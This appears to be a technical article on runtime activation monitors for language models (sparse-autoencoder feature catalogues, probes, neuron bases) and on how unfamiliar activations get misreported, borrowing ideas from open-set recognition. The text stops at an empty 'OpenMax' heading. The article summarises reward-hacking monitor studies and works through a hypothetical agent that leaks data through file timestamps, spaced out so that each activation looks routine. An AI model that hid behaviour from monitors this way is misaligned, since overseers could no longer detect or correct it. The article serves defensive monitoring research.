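# Runtime Feature Monitors and Inputs That Match No Known Feature

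## Feature catalogues, runtime monitors and the kinds of unknown input

A runtime feature monitor translates a neural network's internal state into a list of concepts while people are using the network, and raises an alarm when certain concepts appear. Other runtime monitors read the model's inputs or outputs instead. The fixed, finite set of concepts that a feature monitor can report is its feature catalogue. The network will eventually enter a state that no catalogue entry fits, and a monitor that can report only catalogue entries will then misdescribe that state. Researchers working on image classifiers have studied a similar problem since the early 2010s under the name open-set recognition. An open-set system can label an input "unknown" instead of having to choose among the categories it knows, as a closed-set system must.

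A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for the token, often several thousand long, called an activation. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept or property. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how Anthropic inspected its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists some features from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Their labels include "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "unsafe/risky code patterns".

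Anthropic used these features to study the model, but adding a rule is enough to turn them into a monitor. Suppose the rule raises an alarm whenever "security bypass" exceeds a strength of 4 on any token. While the model is working as a coding agent, the activation on one token breaks down into strengths of 6.1 for "security bypass", 2.0 for "unsafe/risky code patterns" and zero for nearly every other feature. The alarm goes off, and a person or a second model checks what the agent is doing.

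### How a sparse autoencoder builds a catalogue

The features in that example come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a catalogue of features by reconstructing activations from a few features at a time. Researchers use SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies superposition as the likely cause. In superposition, a language model represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of neurons.

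Write $x$ for an activation of $d$ numbers. The SAE's encoder turns it into $m$ feature strengths, where $m$ is much larger than $d$:

$$f(x) = \phi(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned offset, and $\phi$ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths that remain:

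$$\hat{x} = f(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is an offset plus a few directions, each multiplied by its strength. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is the residual, or reconstruction error. Training the basic design means minimising

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

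The first term is the squared length of the residual. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Shu and colleagues point out that without the penalty, an SAE could memorise its training data and never separate out meaningful features. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

This loss favors directions that reduce reconstruction error over the training activations, and it includes no measure of safety. A concept that hardly ever occurs in those activations may therefore get no direction, however dangerous it is.

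SAE designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. The basic design combines an L1 penalty with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The number of active features then varies from input to input, and because the penalty increases with feature strength, it also shrinks the strengths of features that really are present. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features in advance and makes the L1 penalty unnecessary. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its training penalty depends on the number of active features instead of their total strength.

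For a monitor the choice matters most when an activation resembles nothing in the catalogue very closely. The table applies each function to the same two sets of encoder values, one with two strong matches and one with only weak ones. (In practice each design would learn its own weights, so the encoder values would differ too.)

| Encoder values | ReLU | TopK with k = 2 | JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 |
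|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 3.0, 0.4, −1.0 | 5.0, 3.0, 0.4, 0 | 5.0, 3.0, 0, 0 | 5.0, 3.0, 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, −1.0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

On the weak matches the TopK design still reports two features, and the JumpReLU design reports none.

Training produces directions without names, so researchers have to label them. They usually search a large body of text for the passages that activate a direction most strongly, then summarise what those passages have in common. They can also compare the direction with the vectors the model uses for output words and take the nearest words as a label. Either way, the label is inferred from a sample. A feature that responds to something the sample lacks will get a poor label or none. Even a well-labelled feature may activate more weakly on things its label does not cover.

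### Monitors for a known behaviour

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose, as when a coding agent copies the answer key instead of solving the problem. In 2026, two groups built activation monitors to detect reward hacking in language models, and both started from examples of it.

The monitor in Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, runs on SAE features. The researchers took three open models of seven to eight billion parameters (Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) and fine-tuned two versions of each, one on ordinary instructions and one on a dataset of reward-hacking examples. They recorded activations from both versions, trained SAEs on them, rescaled and compressed the feature strengths, and fitted a linear classifier at each monitored layer to tell the two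 versions apart. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$ the classifier gives a probability $p_{t,\ell}$ of reward hacking. The monitor averages these over the set of tokens $T$ in the answer or the written reasoning, and then over the set of monitored layers $\Lambda$:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\ell \in \Lambda}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

It raises an alarm when the result is at least 0.5.

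To test whether the monitor would transfer, Wilhelm and colleagues ran it on unseen model versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. In all three model families, the monitor's score rose with the share of such examples, though it levelled off for Qwen. They also compared the alarms with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of bad cases that trigger an alarm). On the mixed-data versions, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 and was lowest for the Llama version with 5% reward-hacking examples.

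That is a decent result for this behaviour, but the unseen versions had different amounts of the same behaviour, drawn from the same dataset. The classifier also has only two classes, so an activation that resembles neither training version still gets a probability between 0 and 1, and the monitor assigns it to one or the other. Averaging is another weakness, since a short burst of hacking in a long answer may never raise the mean to 0.5. Timing differed by model too. During written reasoning, the signal was high early and then faded in Llama, while in Qwen it grew towards the end.

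*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a simpler detector that needs no SAE. The detector is a probe, a small classifier on activations that detects one labelled property. The researchers found a direction by difference in means, which subtracts the average activations over examples without the property from the average over examples with it. Their examples were simple synthetic pieces of code. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most and found passages about manufacturers tuning computers to do well on a speed test and about a machine-learning system that hid information it would need later.

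Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models reading the written reasoning miss. Going from toy code to full agent runs is a bigger step than going from one fine-tuning mixture to another, so this is the stronger evidence of breadth. That breadth is still within one concept, since a probe for cheating is not trained to detect an agent that leaks customer records when there is no test to cheat on.

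### Other catalogues, and how companies use them

A set of labelled probes is also a catalogue, containing only the features that someone thought to collect examples for. Every feature in it has a label, because each probe starts from one, but the set covers far less of the activation than an SAE does.

Individual neurons can also serve as the features in a catalogue. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, challenge the view that neurons are too tangled to interpret. Each neuron they study adds one fixed vector to the model's running state, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. They choose neurons using evidence that includes automated descriptions and the passages that make the neurons fire, without extra training or labelled examples. In tests on open-weight models, the chosen neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword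 or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A fourth kind of catalogue is free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

OpenAI already runs monitors of this sort. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as Layer 0 of the company's internal monitoring. The layers above the probes are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. If the upper layers receive only what the probes flag, a behaviour that no probe covers will not reach them.

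Anthropic's interest in white-box monitoring, which reads a model's activations, comes partly from doubts about the alternative, reading the model's outputs and written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects the alternative to work less well as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy white-box monitoring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

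### What "matches no known feature" can mean

Suppose a coding agent smuggles information out of a company by hiding messages in file timestamps, a method that nobody who built its monitor had thought of. The monitor could fail to recognise this for several reasons, which require different remedies.

The direction may be missing from the catalogue. The agent's network has a direction for hiding messages in timestamps, but the SAE never learned it, perhaps because the training text contained too few examples. No known feature then represents that part of the activation. Some of it ends up in the residual, and some may falsely raise the strength of features that point in roughly the same direction. The remedy is a larger or better-trained catalogue.

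The SAE may instead have learned the direction, for example as feature 31,407, but nobody has labelled it. The reconstruction is then good and the residual is small. Feature 31,407 fires strongly but triggers no alarm because no rule covers it. Somebody needs to inspect the feature and name it, but the SAE doesn't need to change.

An input may also be unknown because it combines labelled features in a new way. For example, the catalogue contains "file timestamps", "encoding text as numbers" and "avoiding suspicion", and each sometimes appears in harmless work, but the three have not fired together before. A rule that checks features one at a time will miss this combination even if the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly.

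The hardest case for a feature monitor is new behaviour whose activations look ordinary. For example, an agent might encode a message by changing one timestamp an hour over several days. Each change could produce the same activation as a routine file edit, with the message contained only in the sequence. A monitor that checks one activation at a time would then find familiar features at familiar strengths. Checking a longer window or a different layer might reveal something, since the plan presumably leaves a trace somewhere in the network.

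An agent might run a script that somebody else wrote without having any information that the script hides messages. Nothing in the agent's network then represents the hiding. If running this script and running a harmless one produce the same activations at every layer and token, any function of the activations gives the same value for both, so no catalogue, score or threshold can separate them. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the network, such as the script itself or the files.

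Research on distribution shift, much of it about image classifiers, makes a related distinction. Data is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish two kinds. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation of labels to inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass that is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, typically because a new class has appeared, as when a classifier of dogs and cats is given a picture of a fox.

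A feature monitor receives both kinds of input, and how unusual an input looks is an imperfect guide to whether the known labels apply to it. The dog in the raincoat looks unusual, but "dog" is still the right label, and a monitor that rejected every unusual activation would discard many correct descriptions. The fox may look so much like a dog that nothing seems unusual, even though the catalogue has no right label for it.

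### Novelty, harm and the measures of success

Novelty is also distinct from harm. Text in a rare dialect or an obscure programming language may produce activations unlike anything in the training data and still be harmless, while reward hacking is harmful but already familiar. An alarm on "security bypass" measures how closely an input resembles a known harm. A rejection score measures how poorly an input fits what is known, and a high score means only that the catalogue's description of the input is unreliable. A monitor's measured performance depends on whether it was meant to detect harm or novelty.

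The standard measures work for either target. Suppose a monitor gives rejection scores to 20 unknown inputs and 100 known, harmless ones, with these results:

| Rejection score | Unknown inputs | Known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

Recall is the share of inputs the monitor should flag that it does flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of known, harmless inputs that it flags. With the threshold at 0.75, the monitor flags 16 of the 20 unknown inputs and 5 of the 100 known ones, so recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 raises recall to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 10%.

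AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of one unknown and one known input. Each of the 16 unknown inputs at 0.85 scores higher than 95 known ones, each of the three at 0.50 scores higher than 90, and the last scores higher than none. The unknown input therefore scores higher in 1,520 + 270 = 1,790 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 1,790 / 2,000 = 0.895.

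FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that gives 95% recall. For this monitor it is 10%. Many papers on image classifiers instead treat the known inputs as the ones to find, so their FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. The same monitor's FPR95 is 20% under that definition, because the threshold of 0.75 accepts 95 of the 100 known inputs and 4 of the 20 unknown ones. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

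None of these measures accounts for how rare unknown inputs are. If one input in a thousand is unknown, then among 100,000 inputs the threshold of 0.75 will flag about 80 of the 100 unknown ones and nearly 5,000 ordinary ones.

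## How an unknown activation gets described by known features

Take a toy network whose activations have only three numbers, and a catalogue of two features. Feature $f_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ has the label "editing a file", and $f_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ has the label "formatting a date". A coding agent running on this network starts to hide messages in file timestamps. The network has a direction for this, $n = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which the catalogue lacks. On one token the activation contains "editing a file" at strength 2 and the new feature at strength 5:

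$$x = 2f_1 + 5n = (2, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (2, 3, 4)$$

Suppose the monitor measures each feature by its dot product with the activation. It then reports 2 for "editing a file", which is correct, and 3 for "formatting a date", which is wrong because the activation contains no date formatting. The 3 comes entirely from $n$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f_2$. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.) Since 3 is the larger number, anyone reading the report would think the activation mainly represents date formatting.

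The two reported features reconstruct $(2, 3, 0)$ and leave a residual of $(0, 0, 4)$, so the description misses 55% of the activation's squared length (16 out of 29). A monitor that lists only feature strengths does not show this error.

Suppose the new feature points along $n = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ instead. The activation becomes $(6, 3, 0)$, and the monitor reports 6 for "editing a file" and 3 for "formatting a date", with zero residual. The activation would be the same if those two features were actually active at those strengths. No check on this activation alone can therefore detect the mistake, though a check that also uses another layer or token might.

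When the known features are at right angles to one another, as here, two short formulas cover both cases. If the new feature has strength $s$ and feature $f_i$ is really present at strength $a_i$, the monitor reads

$$a_i + s\,(n \cdot f_i)$$

for that feature, and the squared length of the residual is

$$s^2\Bigl(1 - \sum_i (n \cdot f_i)^2\Bigr)$$

When the known features account for more of $n$, more of it becomes false readings and less remains in the residual.

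The overlap can also be negative. With $n = (-0.6, 0, 0.8)$ the activation is $(-1, 0, 4)$. An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it gives zero for "editing a file" even though that feature is present at strength 2. If the label on $f_1$ had been "security bypass", the unknown feature would have prevented the alarm. Whether an unknown feature causes a false alarm or a missed one therefore depends on which known features lie near it or opposite it.

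### Why a large catalogue has no simple outside

Adding a third feature to the catalogue, $f_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, labelled "reading a log", gives the activation $(2, 3, 4)$ an exact description with coefficients 2, 3 and 4. This removes the large residual, but the monitor's output now contains two false statements instead of one.

Real catalogues have many more features than an activation has dimensions. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has activations of 768 numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs for this model with up to 98,304 features, or 128 per dimension. The largest SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public set for Google's Gemma 3 models, have about a million features. That many directions normally span the whole space, so some combination of them will add up to almost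 any activation, including one that contains something entirely new.

What limits the description is sparsity. Let $E_k(x)$ be the smallest share of the activation's squared length that remains after the best description using at most $k$ features:

$$E_k(x) = \min_{|S| \le k,\; a_i \ge 0} \frac{\bigl\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} a_i f_i \bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

For the activation $(2, 3, 4)$ and the catalogue of three features, $E_3$ is 0, $E_2$ is 4/29 (14%), and $E_1$ is 13/29 (45%). So "matches no known feature" can only mean that a few known features don't describe the activation well. This is a matter of degree and depends on how many features count as a few.

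When $k = 2$, the best two features are "formatting a date" at 3 and "reading a log" at 4, but both are false. The description leaves out "editing a file", the only known feature that is really present, so the residual is $(2, 0, 0)$, which points exactly along that feature. The unknown part of the activation ends up in the description, so anyone who searched the residual for the new behaviour would find file editing instead.

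Descriptions can go wrong in this way even when no feature is missing, because the known features in a crowded space overlap. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. If their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two mostly cancel and the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears second and the third is absent, yet the residual is zero. Cui and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, an SAE recovers the true features when they are so sparse that hardly any two are active together, but generally doesn't otherwise. Although this result concerns a mathematical model of SAEs, it means that a small residual is weak evidence of a correct description.

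### Forced answers and silence

A TopK SAE returns $k$ features for an activation, however weak the matches are. It has tens of thousands of features to choose from, so some will always overlap a little with the activation. The output looks like any other unless someone checks whether the feature strengths are unusually low.

A JumpReLU SAE can leave an unknown feature undescribed, but only when that feature is weak. If the SAE's 98,304 known features pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a new feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. If every known feature also had a threshold of 1, a new feature of strength 4 would give the nearest one a value of 0.6, and nothing would activate. At strength 10 the value would be 1.5, so the known feature would activate and wrongly describe the new one. Real features are not random directions, and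 a trained encoder does more than take dot products, so actual overlaps will vary a good deal.

BatchTopK is a compromise between the two designs. During training, it keeps the largest values across a batch of activations, so some activations get more features than others. Leask and colleagues explain that in use it applies a single threshold estimated from the training data. A BatchTopK monitor can therefore also report no features if no value passes the threshold.

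### Why features go missing

An SAE has a fixed number of catalogue entries, and training tends to give them to whatever reduces its loss most. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a budgeting problem. Let $p_i$ be the share of activations in which feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ the number of entries it receives, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss that remains each time it occurs. With $N$ entries in all, training minimises

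$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Suppose that each feature is a single direction that is either present or absent. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no entry, but only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. More entries for the same feature don't reduce the loss further. An entry for feature $i$, which occurs with probability $p_i$, therefore lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1 - \lambda)$, so the $N$ entries go to the $N$ most frequent features. An entry for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens lowers the expected loss by a millionth as much as an entry for one that occurs once in a thousand.

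On this account, a wider SAE adds features for common concepts first, so it learns a rare concept only if it is very wide or if the concept appears more often in its training text. The necessary width may be impractical. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, cite earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for the estimate that capturing rare concepts reliably would take billions of features.

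Extra width may also go to concepts that form curves or surfaces in activation space, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a loop in GPT-2. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that adding entries, each covering a shorter arc, kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of them. They call this tiling. If tiling a common curved feature keeps lowering the loss, the SAE can use entries for it that would otherwise go to rarer features.

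If feature frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a curved feature tiled by $n$ entries falls as $n^{-\beta}$, the number of distinct features an SAE finds depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, further tiling soon reduces the loss less than finding new features does, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the SAE's width $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, an SAE a thousand times wider would find only about 160 times as many features. In one of the paper's simulations, a single curved feature took up so many entries that an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

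Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, since nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. Encouragingly, they also found that the SAEs stopped tiling early when their toy curved features varied in strength as well as direction. For now, rarity is the better-supported explanation.

The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs. A concept missing from one SAE may well be present in another trained the same way.

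### New features and finer versions of old ones

Some features in a larger SAE are new, and others subdivide what a smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to tell these apart, in which they insert a feature from the larger SAE into the smaller one. The feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked if the reconstruction improves. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined SAE now adds it to the reconstruction twice.

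Trying every combination would take too long, so they instead find each larger-SAE feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2 Small, features with a similarity below about 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above it tended to harm it. They class the first group as novel features and the second as reconstruction features. The threshold is empirical, and they set it at 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

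Doubling a GPT-2 SAE's catalogue from 768 to 1,536 features gave 657 novel features, 43% of the larger catalogue. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE lacks this feature, and its closest features have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Where the "make sure" feature is active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error is 3.29, 22% above its 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rises, from 2.23 to 2.52, but by only half as much. The smaller SAE's 22% increase is a much weaker sign of a missing feature than the 55% residual in the toy example.

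The cosine similarities also indicate how much of a missing feature a monitor might misreport. A feature with a similarity of 0.3 to its nearest neighbour has 9% of its squared length along that neighbour. At 0.7 the share is 49%, so a feature can count as new by the stitching test even when nearly half of its squared length lies along a feature already in the catalogue.

Larger SAEs also merge features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two to represent each object. A larger SAE can instead have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one per object. The sparsity penalty favours these combined features, though they add no information. Some of a larger SAE's features are therefore combinations of concepts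 that a smaller one already covered, so the number of features is a poor guide to how much a monitor can recognise.

### The refusal direction

In one case study, the missing concept matters for safety. When a chat model declines a harmful request, its activations shift along the refusal direction. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, computed this direction for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, by difference in means over 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then trained two SAEs on the model's activations, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. One used general text, mostly from the web, and the other used real conversations with chatbots.

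The SAE trained on general text needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. Its closest feature was a coarse one for mentions of harm, which fired on words such as "bomb" whether or not anyone was asking for help. One of the three features that contributed most to its approximation fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. A monitor using this SAE would have described part of the model's refusals in terms of these features.

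The usual quality measures did little to reveal that the general SAE lacked a clean feature for refusal. On chat data, it accounted for 75% of the variance in the activations, only modestly less than the chat SAE's 81%. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the general SAE didn't learn a separate feature for harmful instructions because they are much rarer in general text than harmful content is. In a further test, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat data with activations from the base model, before its chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on general text with activations from the chat model.

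These results all come from one small model, one SAE design (ReLU) and one SAE per dataset. Kissane and colleagues left open whether a much wider SAE trained on general text would do as well.

McDougall and colleagues have since applied this remedy by fine-tuning the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs for chat models on the models' own replies to user prompts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) similarly reports that general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B missed directions in clinical text that specialised SAEs captured. Koriagin and colleagues found a method that takes less compute. They leave the old SAE unchanged and train a second, small one on its residuals in the domain where it does poorly. On Russian text, adding 1,024 features this way raised the share of variance explained for a Qwen model from 46% to 73%, and performance on general text hardly changed. Retraining the whole SAE on United Nations debates worked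 better for those debates but cut the variance explained on general text from 72% to 52%.

These methods repair only gaps that someone has already found, because they need text in which the missing concept is common. No such text exists for a behaviour nobody has foreseen.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined several kinds of refusal and found that they correspond to different directions in the model's activations, although pushing the model along any of them makes it refuse more. A catalogue with only one refusal feature, even a good one, may therefore describe some refusals imprecisely.

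### Neurons as the catalogue

In autumn 2026 several researchers argued for using the network's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

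For a monitor this has a real attraction. An SAE can lack a feature because its training text lacked the concept. Neurons come with the network, so that gap cannot arise. The output of a neuron layer is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, with no reconstruction error. (Neurons do not cover everything, since the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also write to the activation.)

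However, this exactness removes one of the signs a monitor could use to detect something new. If the neurons always account for the whole output of their layer, no input leaves a residual there. The meaning of a neuron, or of a pattern across many neurons, can still be unknown.

Neuron labels, like SAE feature labels, are inferred from samples of text and can miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its automated description does not mention John, so a monitor that relied on the description would have been wrong about this neuron in both contexts. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, so confusion within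 a single firing seems rare.

The 95% accuracy is also limited evidence of how well a monitor would work, because random text is an easy contrast and a monitor's hard cases are inputs that resemble a description without fitting it. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions are most precise where a neuron fires strongly, so we can be less sure of them when an unfamiliar input makes many neurons fire weakly.

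Scale is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A description with 286,000 entries per token is complete in a sense, but no person could read it, and a monitor that shortened it would again have to leave things out.

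The most direct objection comes from *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), in which testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents the test results rest on. testingthewaters also lists inputs on which neuron descriptions should be tried: gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A monitor would most need to answer "unknown" on these kinds of input. Even if every neuron were labeled correctly, a new combination of familiar concepts, such as the timestamp agent's, would still have no entry.

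## Classifiers that can answer "none of the known classes"

An image classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses has the same problem as a feature monitor when someone gives it a picture of a fox: its list of answers has no right entry. The classifier's last layer computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y = j \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{v_i(x)}}$$

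Here $v_j(x)$ is the logit of class $j$ and $N$ is the number of known classes. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one, so cats, dogs and horses share all the probability, whatever the picture contains.

Logits of $(5, 3, 1)$ give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Logits of $(1, -1, -3)$ give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The fox can therefore match all three classes poorly and still be classified as a cat with 87% probability.

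Rejecting any input whose highest probability is low works for a picture that could be either a cat or a dog, but it can miss a picture unlike any known class, because one class may still get a high probability. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, therefore distinguish classification with a reject option from open-set recognition. A classifier with a reject option gives no answer when its confidence is low, but it is still based on the assumption, which open-set recognition drops, that every input belongs to a known class. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that a threshold on softmax probabilities helped only somewhat. It failed on fooling images, which are artificial patterns that are unrecognisable to people but that a network assigns to some class with near certainty.

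### Open space risk

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They call the region far from all known data open space. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where a classifier recognises a given class and 0 elsewhere. Open space risk is the share of the recognised region that lies in open space:

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

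$\mathcal{O}$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both it and the training examples of the class. Open-set recognition means finding the $f$ that minimises

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$$

where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ measures errors on the training data and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without $R_{\mathcal{E}}$, a classifier could reach zero risk by recognising one training image and nothing else.

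Linear classifiers do badly by this measure. A linear classifier for dogs answers "dog" whenever $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is true of everything on one side of a flat boundary. Training puts the boundary between the dogs and the other known animals, but nothing limits how far the "dog" side extends beyond the dogs. In Scheirer and colleagues' example, a raccoon falls on that side and is labelled a dog. Suppose that inputs have two dimensions, the training dogs cover an area of 1, and the ball is a disc of radius 10 cut in half by the boundary. The half labelled "dog" has an area of 157, so more than 99% of it is open space, and a larger disc raises the share towards 100%. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, point out that such classifiers also become more confident with distance from the boundary, so an unknown input far from any data gets a wrong label with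 very high confidence.

Features in a monitor have the same geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature exceeds a strength of 4 when a dot product with the activation, plus an offset, exceeds 4. The alarm on "security bypass" therefore goes off for any activation in half of the space, and most of that half is far from any activation in the SAE's training data.

Scheirer and colleagues proposed the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second flat boundary behind the dogs, parallel to the first. The recognised region becomes the slab between the two boundaries, which is much smaller than a half-space but still extends without limit in the directions parallel to them.

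Curved boundaries can close the region off completely. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, study a classifier that answers "yes" when

$$\sum_i c_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b > 0$$

where the $x_i$ are training examples and the $c_i$ are learned weights. Far from all the examples every exponential is close to zero, so only $b$ is left. The recognised region is bounded if and only if $b$ is negative. Ordinary training can produce either sign, so they changed the training to make $b$ negative.

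### OpenMax, step by step

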